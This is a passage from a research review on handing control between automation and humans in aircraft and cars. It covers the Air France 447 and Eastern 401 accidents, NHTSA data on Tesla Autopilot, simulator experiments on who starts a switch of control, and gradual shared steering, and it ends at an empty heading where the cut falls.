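The stall warning then became misleading. Below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which stopped the warning while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. Lowering the nose, the correct response to a stall, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot appears to have responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

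The investigators had studied other flights that lost airspeed readings in cruise and found similar confusion. Almost all the crews that heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none of the crews studied performed the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. Those flights survived, so the surprise alone was not enough to cause a crash. The large and lasting nose-up input made the difference on flight 447. The investigators could explain how that input began better than why it continued.

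The pilots' main displays showed wrong speeds for at most 61 seconds after the first fault. In principle, the automation could have covered that period by holding the existing attitude and thrust for a minute. The designers could not know how long a blockage would last, but a crew cannot judge this any better in the first five seconds. That is a reason for the automation to hold briefly and then request a handover.

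### Eastern 401: a handover nobody meant to start

On the night of 29 December 1972, Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011, was approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is down failed to come on. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, the captain told the first officer to engage the autopilot, and everyone in the cockpit worked on the light. Within minutes the aircraft flew into the Everglades. The crash killed 99 of the 176 people on board, and two survivors died later.

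A pilot could cancel the autopilot's altitude hold by pushing or pulling the control wheel with a force of 15 or 20 pounds (about 7 or 9 kilograms), depending on which of two computers was in use. The autopilot then kept the aircraft's pitch steady but no longer held its altitude. Unlike at Nagoya, where the autopilot resisted the crew, a modest push was enough to make the pilots responsible for holding altitude.

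According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report Eastern Air Lines, Inc* (1973), the aircraft lurched slightly downward 288 seconds before impact, just as the captain spoke to the flight engineer. The investigators thought the captain might have leaned on the wheel while turning round. This is conjecture, but the flight recorder supports the conclusion that altitude hold was off from about then.

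The engagement lever stayed where it was and no disconnection warning came on, because the autopilot was still working. The only signs were that a panel light went out and "ALT" disappeared from the pilots' displays. The aircraft lost about 100 feet before a nose-up input stopped the descent, some 30 seconds after the lurch, and the crew still did not check the mode.

In the last few minutes one or both pilots reduced the thrust, perhaps by accidentally knocking the levers or to correct a gradual increase in speed. If they did it deliberately, they probably made a mode error. Altitude hold would have adjusted the pitch to keep the aircraft at 2,000 feet, but the autopilot was only holding the pitch steady, so the aircraft descended when the thrust was reduced.

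Another alert, a half-second chime, sounded at 1,750 feet, but nobody reacted. An amber light should have flashed as well. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, however, Eastern's version of the system suppressed the light below 2,500 feet, so the aircraft was too low for it to work even before the descent began. An air traffic controller saw an altitude reading of 900 feet, which he thought might be false, and asked only how things were coming along. Seconds before the crash, the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude."

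The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the crew's failure to monitor the instruments. It also found that the crew did not know how little force would change the aircraft's attitude in this autopilot mode. Eastern required its pilots to use the more automatic modes, so the crew had little experience with this one. All of Woods and Sarter's conditions except the first were clearly present. Whether the first was present depends on what counts as an instruction. The autopilot responded to a force on the wheel, as its designers intended, but the captain would not have thought of that force as an instruction.

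### Did Tesla's Autopilot let go just before impact?

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The claim that Autopilot had switched itself off less than a second before 16 crashes, which spread widely in 2022, slightly misstated a finding by the American road safety regulator.

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examined 16 crashes in which Teslas struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* treated this average as 16 separate instances, but the average shows only that Autopilot released control less than a second before impact in at least one crash and possibly all 16. The average would be below one second if Autopilot had released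 control half a second before every impact, but it would also be 0.94 seconds if Autopilot had released control at the moment of impact in 15 crashes and 15 seconds before it in the other. The sample included only crashes into these kinds of vehicles, so it gives no rate for Autopilot crashes in general.

The average shows that these releases came too late to work as handovers. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers 31 metres in a second, and the average take-over time in experiments is more than two seconds. A claim that Autopilot was off at impact would therefore be very weak evidence of who had been driving.

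Crashes in which Autopilot disengaged just before impact still counted in the federal data, because the reporting order covered any crash with such a system active in the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla's published statistics also include crashes in which Autopilot was on within the five seconds before impact. Futurism wrote that NHTSA's finding of late disengagements called into question crash reports that had seemed to clear the system. NHTSA did not say why Autopilot disengaged. Automatic emergency braking intervened in about half of the crashes, so some of the disengagements may have been a side effect of that braking, or of the driver braking or steering at the last moment.

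The handover had failed well before the last second. In the crashes with video, the scene would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the collision, although the cars detected every driver's hands on the wheel. In nine of these crashes, the system issued no reminder to pay attention until the final minute, so the drivers had apparently satisfied its attention check without paying attention. In four of the nine, it issued no reminder at all during its last period of use.

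NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a larger review, supports this reading. It includes 109 crashes into vehicles, objects or people for which investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those 59. Autopilot kept driving for most of that time, and neither the driver nor the car started a handover early enough to help. A driver who expected the car to brake would have been surprised that it did not, and Autopilot released control too late to add much to that surprise.

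### Silent failures in driving experiments

In driving research, a *silent failure* occurs when automation stops working properly without a signal. In a 2019 review of take-over experiments, Anthony McDonald and colleagues listed silent failures among the four factors that significantly influence take-over time. They also found that drivers respond to a take-over much as they do to an emergency in manual driving, but later.

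Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues measured this delay in a 2020 simulator experiment. Some drives used ordinary cruise control, where drivers know they must brake themselves. Others used adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes for traffic but here failed silently when the vehicle ahead slowed down. Drivers braked later with the adaptive system. With both systems, they reacted sooner when the situation became critical faster.

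The experiment tested two explanations for the delays. One was that supervising automation makes drivers less alert. The other was that drivers predict how the vehicle ahead should appear to grow if the system is braking properly, and react once the view departs from that prediction. Both explanations fitted the delays well, but the second did so without changing the values that described ordinary driving. In that model, a silent failure is a small-scale automation surprise, in which the driver needs extra time because he or she at first attributes the signs of trouble to the system's normal behaviour.

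Similarly, Callum Mole and colleagues (2020) found that when automated steering failed, drivers' response time depended on how severe the failure was and how mentally occupied they were. A gentle failure gives drivers more time to respond but is harder to notice. The study's statistical model predicted many unsafe outcomes in plausible situations.

A calculation shows how much the road matters. A car 1.8 metres wide is travelling at 108 kilometres an hour in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side, when the automation stops steering.

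| Where steering stops | Path of the car | Time until it leaves the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Straight road | Half a degree off the direction of the lane | 3.4 seconds |
| Bend with a radius of 500 metres | Straight on | 1.0 second |

If a chime sounds when the system releases control, a quick driver might save the car on the straight road but probably not in the bend. Without a chime, the driver must first notice the drift, which uses up part of the 3.4 seconds.

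Announcing an abrupt release helps drivers, but they still need time to take over. Brian Mok and colleagues (2015) switched off the automation while 30 distracted drivers were 2, 5 or 8 seconds from a hazard in a simulator. Few of those with two seconds got past it safely, while most of those with five or eight did. These experiments used different roads, tasks and failures, so they do not show how many seconds an announcement saves. They all show that drivers need time after learning of the handover, and a silent failure means they learn of it later.

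### Does asking for control avoid surprise?

The argument for handover on request is that people cannot be surprised by a handover if they choose when it happens. A deliberate request removes the first of Woods and Sarter's conditions for surprise, that the automation acts without an instruction, but it does not fill gaps in the person's understanding or improve the feedback.

A driver's takeover also has to be deliberate. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver had apparently overridden Autopilot's steering by accident or without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automated steering but left the cruise control on. The car then held its speed while nobody steered, and in 43 of the 55 cases it crashed less than five seconds later. A second set of 510 crashes, which investigators mostly examined in less detail, contained 56 more of this type.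 NHTSA recorded no deaths in these 111 crashes.

These crashes resemble Eastern 401 more closely than they do the crashes into fire engines. In both cases, a person's movement returned one task to human control while the machine kept doing another, which made everything seem normal. When an L-1011 holds its heading or a Tesla holds its speed, the automation appears to be on. Disconnecting all of the automation at once is more disruptive, but people are more likely to notice it.

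If turning the wheel also switched off the cruise control, the driver would feel the car start to slow down. But the car would also slow unexpectedly whenever the driver steered round a pothole, perhaps with a lorry close behind. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested avoided part of the problem by pausing the steering assistance while the driver steered and then resuming it. That makes an accidental override less dangerous, provided that the assistance does resume, but the driver has to keep track of when it is on.

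Even someone who deliberately requests control may not know the vehicle's condition. The captain at Nagoya knew when he took over, but he did not know that the stabilizer was at its nose-up limit. The driver who brakes beside a drifting lorry knows that they now control the speed, but may not know whether the car is still helping with the steering, or that it has been steering slightly to one side to compensate for a soft tyre. Looking at the road or the instruments before requesting control does not reveal a problem that the automation is masking.

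### Advance notice, and a reason

The most direct remedy is to warn people before they have to take control. Remo van der Heiden and colleagues (2017) played warning sounds well before the handover request to drivers using a phone in a simulator. These drivers looked at the road more before the handover and put their task aside earlier than drivers without the warning. Vogl and colleagues, in their review for the US Army, also recommend ample warning when automation hands over a task.

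Some handovers allow no such notice. The autopilot on flight 447 lost its airspeed readings within seconds, and a car that does not recognise a parked fire engine cannot warn the driver about it. When early notice is impossible, the content of the message matters more. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), an American design standard published six years before the accident, required automated systems to keep users informed of their mode and intent and to report failure or degradation. Flight 447's A330 reported several losses of function, but the crew had to work out the common cause themselves.

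Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) found some evidence that drivers do better when a car gives reasons for its actions. In their simulator, a car that was about to brake by itself announced what it was doing, why, or both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly, while those who heard only the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, drove better. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but liked the announcements less. The car was braking rather than handing over control, so applying the result to handovers is an extrapolation, though a plausible one, since an autopilot alarm also reports an action without a reason.

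### Displays of the system's confidence

A confidence display shows continuously how well the automation is working, so that a handover is less likely to be a surprise. It has done better in experiments than most remedies. Johannes Beller and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers a symbol that appeared when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers kept a larger safety margin than drivers without the symbol. Tove Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some drivers in simulated snow a continuous estimate of the car's ability to drive itself. These drivers took over faster when necessary than drivers without it, even though they had spent more time looking away from the road.

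Drivers who can rely on the display, as in that second result, can safely look away for longer, but they are then relying on another piece of automation. Alexander Kunze and colleagues (2019) also found that take-overs were safer when a display showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number, but watching it increased drivers' workload and interfered with their other tasks.

Pilots also benefited from seeing how a computer aid's confidence changed. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its confidence from moment to moment. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

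The weakness of uncertainty displays is that a system can report high confidence when it is wrong. A camera system that mistakes a white lorry for bright sky may report high confidence until the collision. These experiments instead tested conditions such as snow and growing ice, which degrade performance gradually and in ways the system can measure, or uncertainty signals that the researchers controlled. If a display correctly signals 19 failures in 20, drivers may become less prepared for the twentieth than they would have been without the display. An hour in a simulator cannot show whether this happens over months of use.

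### Confirming what has moved

When pilots transfer control between themselves, one says aloud that they have control and the other acknowledges it. The NTSB noted that nobody on Eastern 401 had made such a "positive delegation of aircraft control" after engaging the autopilot, so each pilot could assume that someone or something else was monitoring the altitude. The pilots of flight 447 did make the exchange within seconds, which established who was flying but gave them no information about how the aircraft would now respond.

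A useful handover confirmation would specify who controls which tasks. The message "You have the steering; cruise control is still on" would address the accidental overrides in Teslas, as long as it came immediately and in a form that a distracted driver would notice. For Eastern 401, the equivalent would have been a clear signal that the autopilot was no longer holding altitude. After the crash, the NTSB asked for something close to this, a light that would keep flashing whenever the aircraft left its selected altitude, including below 2,500 feet.

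The evidence for confirmation comes mainly from accidents in which it was missing or incomplete. This evidence is weaker than the experiments on confidence displays, because accident reports leave out the flights that went well without confirmation. Confirmation also takes time, so it suits a planned handover before a motorway exit, where the machine can keep control until the driver has responded. After an abrupt release, the machine no longer has control, and a message can only help the person understand what has happened.

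## Experiments that compare who starts the switch

If automation surprises people because it makes changes they didn't ask for, they should find it easier to follow when they start each change themselves. Several laboratories have tested this by giving some participants a machine that switches control of a task by itself and others a machine that switches only when they tell it to.

Switching involves two transfers, one to the machine and a later handover back to the person. Most researchers have been more interested in the first. An experiment can therefore compare "machine-initiated" with "human-initiated" automation without testing handover on request, for example if a timer always returns the task.

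### Who gives the gauges back

Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, varied both transfers. In the first of two experiments for NASA, 17 students ran a fictional water system on a computer. Their main task was to keep two reservoirs within limits. They also had to reset any of four gauges that rose too high and click on a bar whenever it turned red. The computer could take over only the gauge task.

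In one arrangement, students pressed a key to give the gauges to the computer and pressed it again to take them back. In another, the computer took the gauges when a student's performance fell below a standard, and the student decided when to take them back. In a third, the computer also returned the gauges once performance had recovered, and announced this with a tone and a new label on the screen. Montgomery tried two performance standards for each of the last two arrangements, and the table averages the results.

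| Who gave the gauges to the computer | Who returned them | Screen updates with the computer in charge | High gauges reset | Mode errors per update with the computer in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | 19 | 86% | 1.4% |
| Computer | Student | 53 | 93% | 6.1% |
| Computer | Computer | 30 | 87% | 9.4% |

Students did best on the gauges and the red bar when the computer took over the gauges, the student took them back, and the standard covered all three tasks. They controlled the reservoirs equally well under every arrangement. Montgomery attributes the gain to heavier use of the computer. When students had to take the gauges back themselves, they left them with the computer for almost twice as long.

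The students scored the most points when they controlled both transfers, averaging 1,714 compared with 1,367 under the arrangement that did best on the gauges. But they earned no points for gauges that the computer reset. After Montgomery gave them credit for those resets, the two averages were almost identical.

A mode error here meant pressing a gauge key while the computer controlled the gauges. The error rate was higher when the computer made both transfers than when it took the gauges and students took them back. But multiplying the averages in the table gives about three mode errors per session in both cases, because the computer controlled the gauges for less time when it also returned them. Students who made both transfers themselves made about one mode error every four sessions.

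These extra key presses were also harmless, because the computer was already looking after the gauges. After a handover to a person, the dangerous mistake is to do nothing because the person thinks the computer still has the task. Montgomery did not count such lapses separately. They may partly explain why students missed more high gauges when the computer returned the task, but the computer was also doing less of the work.

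### A signal instead of a switch

Montgomery suspected that students made more mode errors because the computer only informed them of changes. In the second experiment, with 18 students, the computer signalled when control of the gauges should switch in either direction, and the student pressed the key. If the student ignored the signal and performance stayed beyond the standard, the mode label changed from white to blue, green, yellow and then red.

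Mode error rates did not differ significantly between this arrangement and the one in which the computer took the gauges and the student returned them. Montgomery inferred that the signal had removed the extra errors in the first experiment. That is plausible, but the second experiment had no condition in which the computer made both transfers by itself. The apparent fall comes from comparing different students on a task with different difficulty settings, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 18. Students who controlled both transfers without signals again had the lowest error rate, 1.1%, although the difference was significant only when the reservoirs were hard to control.

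*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment that directly compares signalled and automatic changes. The participants were 24 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. They performed four tasks at once on a desktop simulator, in four ten-minute blocks. A model estimated their workload from the tasks on the screen. When the estimate was too high, the system chose a task to automate, and when it was too low, the system chose one to return to the aviator.

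In "forced" blocks, the system made each change immediately, and the aviator could not start or reverse one. In "voluntary" blocks, a switch on the display turned red or green to suggest a change, and the aviator decided whether to make it. Lu and colleagues count a transfer that follows a suggestion as started by the person, so by their rule the experiment varied who started the transfer in both directions.

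Pilots understood the situation much better with voluntary changes (eta squared was 0.58, and anything above 0.14 is conventionally called large). They also trusted the automation more and spent less time checking tasks that the machine was doing. Their workload depended mainly on the display, and was higher with an extra panel showing the workload estimate and the system's thresholds. The best results overall came from voluntary changes without the panel. The panel's effect need not contradict the finding by Koo and colleagues that drivers do better when a car gives a reason for braking, because a short spoken reason takes less attention than a graph.

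The advantage in understanding comes partly from the test itself. One question asked which tasks the machine had performed during the previous round, and an aviator who had pressed the switches was likely to remember. The trust results are also ambiguous, because a task could come back at any moment in a forced block, and an aviator who kept checking it may have been preparing for its return rather than distrusting the machine. Forced blocks also allowed no override, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of who starts a change from the effect of being unable to refuse it. Most real systems that start a handover still let the person intervene.

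### Drivers who take over and drivers whom the car asks

In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) tested how a car returns control to its driver. Sixteen drivers each completed 12 trials in a desktop simulator. Each trial began with five minutes of automated driving on a motorway, while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. In one condition, a recorded voice then said "Please, take over," and in the other, the driver took over without a message. Drivers asked for control by holding the wheel and pressing a button. They received only the steering, because cruise control stayed on.

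| | Driver started | Car asked |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to request control | 9.5 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| Range from the 5th to the 95th percentile | 2.4 to 33.6 seconds | 2.7 to 8.0 seconds |
| When the clock started | Driver stopped the arrow task | Car played the message |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Timing started at different events for the two groups, which makes their times hard to compare. For drivers who received a message, the measured time included hearing it and putting the arrow task aside. Drivers who started the take-over themselves had already put the task aside when timing began. They were slower even so, and timing both groups from the moment they put the task aside would widen the gap.

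Taking longer was not worse here, since there was no deadline. These drivers also held the wheel for 1.25 seconds longer before pressing the button, and Maggi and colleagues suggest that the drivers were checking the traffic and their own readiness. Some people seem to decide to take over first and prepare afterwards, which is safe only while the car keeps driving. Lu and de Winter's argument that a person who starts a transfer has usually prepared for it may therefore need a small correction.

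For the "self-started" take-overs, the researchers had told drivers to take over after 280 arrow searches, and a counter showed how many remained, so the drivers were not choosing freely. The experiment therefore shows what happens when drivers set their own pace after an instruction. These drivers had not been looking at the road and had no reason to hurry, unlike a driver who brakes because a lorry is drifting.

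Maggi and colleagues also report that drivers were more engaged when they started the take-over. The best evidence comes from trials of a stepwise transfer in which the car kept steering strongly for a while after the request. Drivers who had started the take-over put about 46% more effort into the wheel than those the car had asked to take over. When the car gave little or no steering help, there was no significant difference. Drivers who had started the take-over also looked at the road ahead more (74% of the time against 65%), but that difference was not significant.

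One explanation is that people assume whoever starts a handover is in charge of it. When the car prompts a driver to take over, the driver may therefore let the car complete the handover. If so, a car that starts a handover and then keeps helping needs to show the driver how much of the steering it is still doing.

The statistical support is weak. The differences in take-over time, workload and the number of steering corrections later in the drive each have a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and the researchers tested many measures on only 16 people.

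Drivers later had to change lanes, sometimes with a car in their blind spot. The simulator had no side view, so they had to rely on forces in the steering wheel to detect that car. Drivers who had spent 15 seconds in the first stage of the transfer crashed half as often as those who had spent two seconds, but who had started the take-over made no significant difference to safety.

### The work of deciding

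In the best-known comparison, Bailey and colleagues varied only who gave a task to the machine. They ran two experiments with 40 students each and analysed data from 36 students in each. The students kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks and watched for failures in an automatic system. In the first experiment, an EEG index switched the tracking task between student and machine. In the second, students pressed a key to make the machine track for ten seconds.

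Each experiment had a *yoked* control group, in which every participant received the same sequence of switches as someone in the main group but had no influence over it. Both groups therefore had equal amounts of automation at the same moments, so any difference between them must come from the link between the person and the switching.

| Who controlled the switching | Workload (0 to 100) | Error on the fuel task | Instrument readings recalled |
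|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own EEG | 58.6 | 160 | 68% |
| Another person's EEG | 63.3 | 146 | 61% |
| Participant's own key presses | 73.5 | 183 | 64% |
| Another person's key presses | 60.5 | 128 | 71% |

In the NASA version of the paper, the EEG and key-press groups differed significantly only in workload. The version published in 2006 also reports better awareness of the instruments with the EEG system. Bailey and colleagues compared participants from separate experiments, which is normally a weakness, but the two yoked groups gave similar workload ratings, so the samples were probably alike.

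The stronger evidence is within the second experiment. Students who could press the key reported more workload and did worse on the fuel task than students who received the same switches without asking. Bailey and colleagues explain that the students with the key had the extra job of monitoring their own performance to decide when they needed help. Most used the automation only about 7% of the time. That is about 19 key presses over three 15-minute trials, too few for the pressing itself to have been much of a burden.

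The paper also reports that students who called for automation more often tracked worse and felt busier. This is weak evidence of cause, since students who were struggling would naturally call for more help. The analysis overstates the evidence by treating three trials from each of the 18 students as 54 independent observations, although each student rated workload only once.

No student chose when to take the tracking task back, which is the experiments' main limitation as evidence about handover to a person. The task returned after ten seconds or when the EEG rule required it. The experiments are good evidence that asking a machine for help takes effort, but they did not test asking a machine for control.

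Brian Kidwell and colleagues (2012) came closer with a simulation of several drones. Under one scheme, operators could raise or lower the level of automation for an image-analysis task whenever they liked. Under the other, the computer adjusted it according to their performance. Operators who set the level themselves had a higher workload, but they were better at detecting changes on the screen and more confident in their decisions.

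Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the improvement in detecting changes as slight and report that operators took slightly longer over the images when they set the level of automation. Managing the automation seems to have slowed their work on the images, while their alertness to other things improved. But a change of level is a smaller change than a handover, because the operator had a part in the task at both levels. At the highest level, the machine acted on its own recommendation unless the operator vetoed it, and at a medium level it waited for consent.

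Juergen Sauer and colleagues (2012) found the opposite pattern for workload. They trained 36 participants on a simulated process plant for three hours and then tested them for four hours, partly under loud noise. One group chose the level of automation themselves. In the second group, the system changed the level in response to events, and in the third, it did so in response to the operator's performance. No group clearly performed best. Participants who chose the level managed the plant more actively and were more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

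Both results can be right because the experiments differed. Bailey's students had 20 minutes of practice and a key that gave them only ten seconds of relief, so they had to keep deciding whether to press it. Sauer's participants knew their system well and could choose a level of automation and leave it there. A trigger based on performance is also unpleasant in a way that an EEG trigger is not, because operators learn from every switch that they have been doing badly.

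Other comparisons have mixed results. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 articles. In one, by Park and colleagues (2018), performance was better and workload lower when the machine started the switch. In another, by Sauer and colleagues (2013), performance was also better when the machine started it, but people had less workload, better awareness and more trust when they started it themselves. Chen and colleagues (2017) found that neither method gave the best performance while preserving awareness.

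### Whether the machine picks better moments

A machine that starts transfers could help by saving the person the effort of deciding or by choosing better moments. Comparisons with yoked groups, who receive someone else's sequence of switches, test the second possibility, and the results are mixed. Bailey and colleagues found no overall advantage for students whose own EEG controlled the switching over yoked students. However, people with a complacent attitude to automation were less aware of the instruments when the sequence was not their own. Prinzel and colleagues, as described earlier, had found an advantage when a person's own index controlled the switching.

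Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory had the same doubt. Ruff and Calhoun describe experiments in which operators did better when the level of automation followed their performance than when it stayed fixed. The gain might have come from the changes themselves, which could have kept people alert. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared changes triggered by performance with changes triggered by a clock. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, which had 24 participants in total. The groups also had different numbers of changes, so Ruff and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with yoked participants.

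Sauer later tried many versions of a performance-based trigger on data from operators of a simulated plant, varying the task, the baseline and the size of the performance drop that triggered a switch. None was convincingly effective. They were generally better at detecting when a switch was needed than at avoiding false alarms, so a system built on them would tend to switch too often.

These results count against the idea that a computer can tell when a person should have a task, but not against all unprompted handovers. In these simulations one moment was much like another, whereas a car approaching roadworks has information about the road that makes some moments far better than others for a handover.

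### The case for letting people choose

The best-known argument for adaptable automation compares it to delegation. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman (2007) proposed that people should be able to instruct a machine as a supervisor instructs a capable subordinate, in broad terms or in detail. They described a trade-off in which letting the machine make more decisions about how to divide the work saves the person the effort of managing it but makes the machine less predictable. Perceptronics Solutions (2007) summarises the principle as putting the user "in charge of the adaptation", free to choose when to give the machine a task.

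Gloria Calhoun, who had worked on the Air Force experiments with both kinds of automation, took this side in a 2022 paper titled *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*. One reason, given in her earlier report with Ruff, is that operators who set the level themselves may stay more involved, because delegating a task requires them to think about it. Ruff and Calhoun acknowledge that this adds to the operator's workload, and propose making delegation easier. They helped to develop a prototype that let a drone operator move between flying by hand and giving a spoken command for a whole series of automated actions. Nineteen drone operators rated it favourably, but their ratings do not show whether they would take control at the right moments.

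People also differ in the level of automation they choose. In the Air Force comparison, strongly extraverted participants tended to pick the level at which the machine acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted participants tended to pick the level at which it waited for their consent. If this holds more widely, two operators with the same adaptable system could get very different amounts of practice at the task they may have to take over.

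The main practical objection to letting operators choose the level of automation is that they rarely change it. In process-control experiments, Sauer and Chavaillaz (2018) found that operators of adaptable automation changed the level as little as possible. Saghafian and colleagues add that such operators fail to build a full understanding of the system. Operators may also notice too late that they need help, or be too busy to choose a suitable level.

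This inertia can help or harm, depending on which mode the operator starts in. Bailey's students preferred to track by hand, so they stayed in practice, while Montgomery's students tended to leave the gauges with the computer once it had taken them over. A driver on a long motorway journey is in the same position as Montgomery's students. Without prompts, being free to take over at any time may do little to keep the driver ready.

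Sauer and colleagues (2013) suggested a compromise in which the system notifies operators that more help is available and lets them decide whether to use it. Montgomery's signal and the voluntary blocks in the Army experiment used the same approach for switches both to and from automation. The person still has to respond, but no longer has to keep checking whether a change is due, the extra task that Bailey and colleagues blamed for the higher workload.

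### What a meta-analysis adds

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combines 35 studies of automation that can change its share of the work. The search returned 280 records, about 50 of them worth reading in full. In the pooled results, this automation improved performance by 0.35 standard deviations, safety-related measures by 0.30, workload by 0.50 and trust by 0.40.

Johnson grouped automation that switches by itself with automation that switches on request, and compared that group with fixed automation or manual work, so these pooled figures do not show who should start a switch. Johnson also classified the studies by who had authority over the switch, but does not report results for each type separately. The figures therefore do not test the recommendation, which may be sound, that systems should share the initiative with a person who can quickly override them.

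Even the overall figures warrant caution. Johnson does not list the 35 studies or say how much their results varied. The three confidence intervals in the text are all exactly 0.50 wide, which is odd because different sets of studies measured each outcome. Johnson also gives Sauer's 2012 experiment as an example of a null result, but it had no fixed or manual condition and so does not fit the stated rule for including studies.

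### What the results jointly show

| Experiment | Who returned work to the person | Result when the person had more say |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, first experiment | Student or computer | Fewer mode errors, same control of the main task |
| Vogl and colleagues | Pilot after a suggestion, or system | Better understanding, more trust |
| Maggi and colleagues | Driver on instruction, or car | Slower start, more steering effort, slightly more workload |
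| Kidwell and colleagues | Operator or computer, by changing the level | More workload, better detection of changes |
| Sauer and colleagues (2012) | Operator or system, by changing the level | More active management, no clear gain in performance |
| Bailey and colleagues | Timer or EEG rule, never the student | More workload |

Choosing when to switch usually adds to workload. The largest increase came from asking for help. Only Maggi directly measured the effect of taking a task back, and found a difference of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. Workload is therefore a better reason for machines to offer help unprompted than to hand back control unprompted.

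People tend to have better awareness when they make the decision, partly because someone who has just pressed a switch knows its position. That knowledge matters, because a driver who doesn't notice a handover lacks it. The evidence that people also follow the rest of the situation better is weaker. It comes from a slight improvement in Kidwell's experiment and from the Army experiment, where pilots in the forced condition had no way to refuse.

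Neither method consistently produces better performance. In Montgomery's experiments, the arrangements with better scores on the gauges were mostly those in which the computer did more of the work, so the scores are a poor guide to how well people perform once they have the task back. In all six experiments, the machine was always able to continue, so the results apply to handovers that can wait, such as giving a driver some steering to keep them alert, and hardly at all to urgent ones, such as those in the last ten seconds before roadworks.

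The most direct evidence for involving the person in the return of control is the count of mode errors, although it comes from 35 students in one laboratory. The students made the fewest errors when they pressed the key for every change, and probably fewer when they pressed it after a signal than when the computer only announced a change it had already made. Requiring a key press is a precaution that takes little effort, as long as the machine can keep the task until the person responds.

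## Gradual and negotiated handover

A key press makes it clear who has a task, but it moves the whole task all at once. In a car, this can upset the steering even if the driver is ready. While the automation steers round a bend, its motor holds the wheel against the tyres, which push it back towards the centre. *Transferring From Automated to Manual Driving When Traversing a Curve* explains that these forces no longer balance if the motor's force suddenly disappears. According to *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, steering can become unstable whether the car or the driver starts the transfer, even if the driver is watching the road. Both papers propose a period in which the driver and the machine steer together.

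### Fading the machine out

The usual formula for combining two people's or machines' steering, given by Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, is a weighted sum:

steering = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × machine's input

When λ is 0, the machine steers alone, and when λ is 1, the driver does. In a gradual handover, λ rises over several seconds. The table shows the resulting wheel angle in three invented cases where λ rises steadily for five seconds. In the first two, the road bends and the machine commands the 10-degree wheel angle that the bend requires. In the last, the road is straight and the driver swerves around an obstacle that the machine has not detected.

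| Time | λ | Bend, driver steers 6° | Bend, driver does nothing | Driver swerves 20°, machine holds 0° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 | 10° | 10° | 0° |
| 1 second | 0.2 | 9.2° | 8° | 4° |
| 2.5 seconds | 0.5 | 8° | 5° | 10° |
| 5 seconds | 1 | 6° | 0° | 20° |

The fade gives a driver who is steering too little a few seconds to notice and correct it. It does not save a driver who does nothing. Halfway through, the wheel is turned only half as far as the bend requires, so a timed fade has the same result as an abrupt release, only more slowly. The fade also hinders a driver who rightly swerves when the machine is wrong, because after one second only a fifth of the swerve has reached the front wheels.

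The formula fits cars in which a computer mixes the two commands. In *haptic* shared control, the driver and a motor instead push on the same steering wheel, which stays connected to the front wheels. The driver can feel which way the motor is steering and can overpower it. During a handover, the motor's force fades, while the driver's force is never scaled down.

The fade can adapt to the driver instead of following a fixed timetable. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) had 26 people take over a real car at 36 kilometres an hour. With a fixed fade, drivers needed about 8 seconds after the request to steer steadily. When the motor adapted its force to the driver's state and steering, they needed 4.4 seconds. The experiment did not test immediate release or emergencies, so it is stronger evidence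 for adapting the fade than for using a fade at all.

The same method can apply to speed. In *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a driver leaving a platoon of automated cars that follow each other only half a second apart. A driver who suddenly gets control may find the gap frightening and brake hard. Their controller blends the driver's acceleration with the machine's, but it keeps disturbances from growing down the line of cars only while the driver's share is below 32.7%. That share has to reach 100% by the end of a handover, so blending can cover only the early part. The car presumably has to open up a larger gap before the driver's share can rise further.

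### Gradual and immediate transfer compared

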